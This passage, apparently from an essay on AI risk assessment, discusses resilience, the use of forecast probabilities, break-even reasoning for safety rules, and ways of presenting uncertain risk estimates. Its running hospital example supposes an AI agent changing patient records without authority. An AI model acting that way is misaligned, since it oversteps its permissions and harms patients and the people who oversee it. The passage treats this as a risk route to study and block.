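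Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now focus less on forecasts and more on what to do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly it transforms society. They want a broad range of defences, with resilience at the centre. Their new research organisation will study, among other things, the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what happens in society. For a dangerous capability, those would include the middle steps of a harm chain.

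Resilience is attractive when the probabilities are in doubt because it can help against many routes to harm at once. Good backups let a hospital restore its records whether an AI agent, a thief or a careless employee damaged them. Resilience does less against harms that nobody can recover from, which are the ones that existential risk estimates cover.

Forecasters have defended the use of probabilities. Hickman (2024), then working at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful to policymakers. Stated forecasts let people check who has been accurate about AI progress and can be used alongside scenario planning.

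A more basic reply is that a government without a stated probability still has to decide, and its decision can imply one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $400 billion. Judged by cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if the probability *p* of the disaster satisfies

p × 0.5 × $400 billion > $1 billion,

or p > 0.5%. An official who rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the probability were below 0.5%. Writing that down gives other people something to challenge.

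The official no longer needs an exact probability, only a view on whether *p* is above or below 0.5%, which is an easier question. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this doesn't give anyone a better estimate of *p*. But if all the credible estimates are on the same side of 0.5%, the disagreement between them doesn't affect this decision.

### Four ways to present the same risk

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Stars are therefore on at least 1/6 of the sides and at most 4/6. Someone who has to give a single probability of rolling a star might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

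Lohn shows that an expert's 25% estimate of catastrophe can be ambiguous. It could mean that the evidence for a catastrophe has a weight of 25% and the evidence against it 75%. It could also mean weights of 0.1% and 0.3%, with the remaining 99.6% representing ignorance. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

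A range shows some of this uncertainty. Suppose the researchers in the running example put the conditional probability of each of their five steps between 20% and 80%. The product is then between 0.03% and 33%, which is too wide to settle most decisions. It reaches either end only if all five estimates are wrong in the same direction, but that can easily happen when one person's outlook affects them all. Bates preferred a chart of the whole spread in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, where readers could see the dangerous possibilities that the headline 1.6% didn't show.

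| Presentation | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | Comparing a risk with a threshold or another risk | Looks precise; hides weak evidence and missing routes |
| Range | Showing whether the uncertainty affects the decision | May be too wide to use; can still leave out other routes |
| Diagram without numbers | Finding places to intervene | Gives no priorities; a vivid story may seem too likely |
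| Several routes side by side | Showing what remains after blocking one route | May count a route twice; a longer list may seem more alarming |

The experiments on unpacking would lead us to expect the last two dangers. Researchers can reduce them by marking where the routes overlap and giving a combined range as well as a range for each route.

The hospital example shows why that is worth the extra space. If the two routes are independent, the second team's 0.7% for the agent changing records and the 1.5% for staff following its advice combine to 2.2%. Replacing the 0.7% with the first team's 1.8% raises the total to 3.3%. The regulator should require the safeguards in either case, and can also see that stopping the agent from changing records won't be enough.
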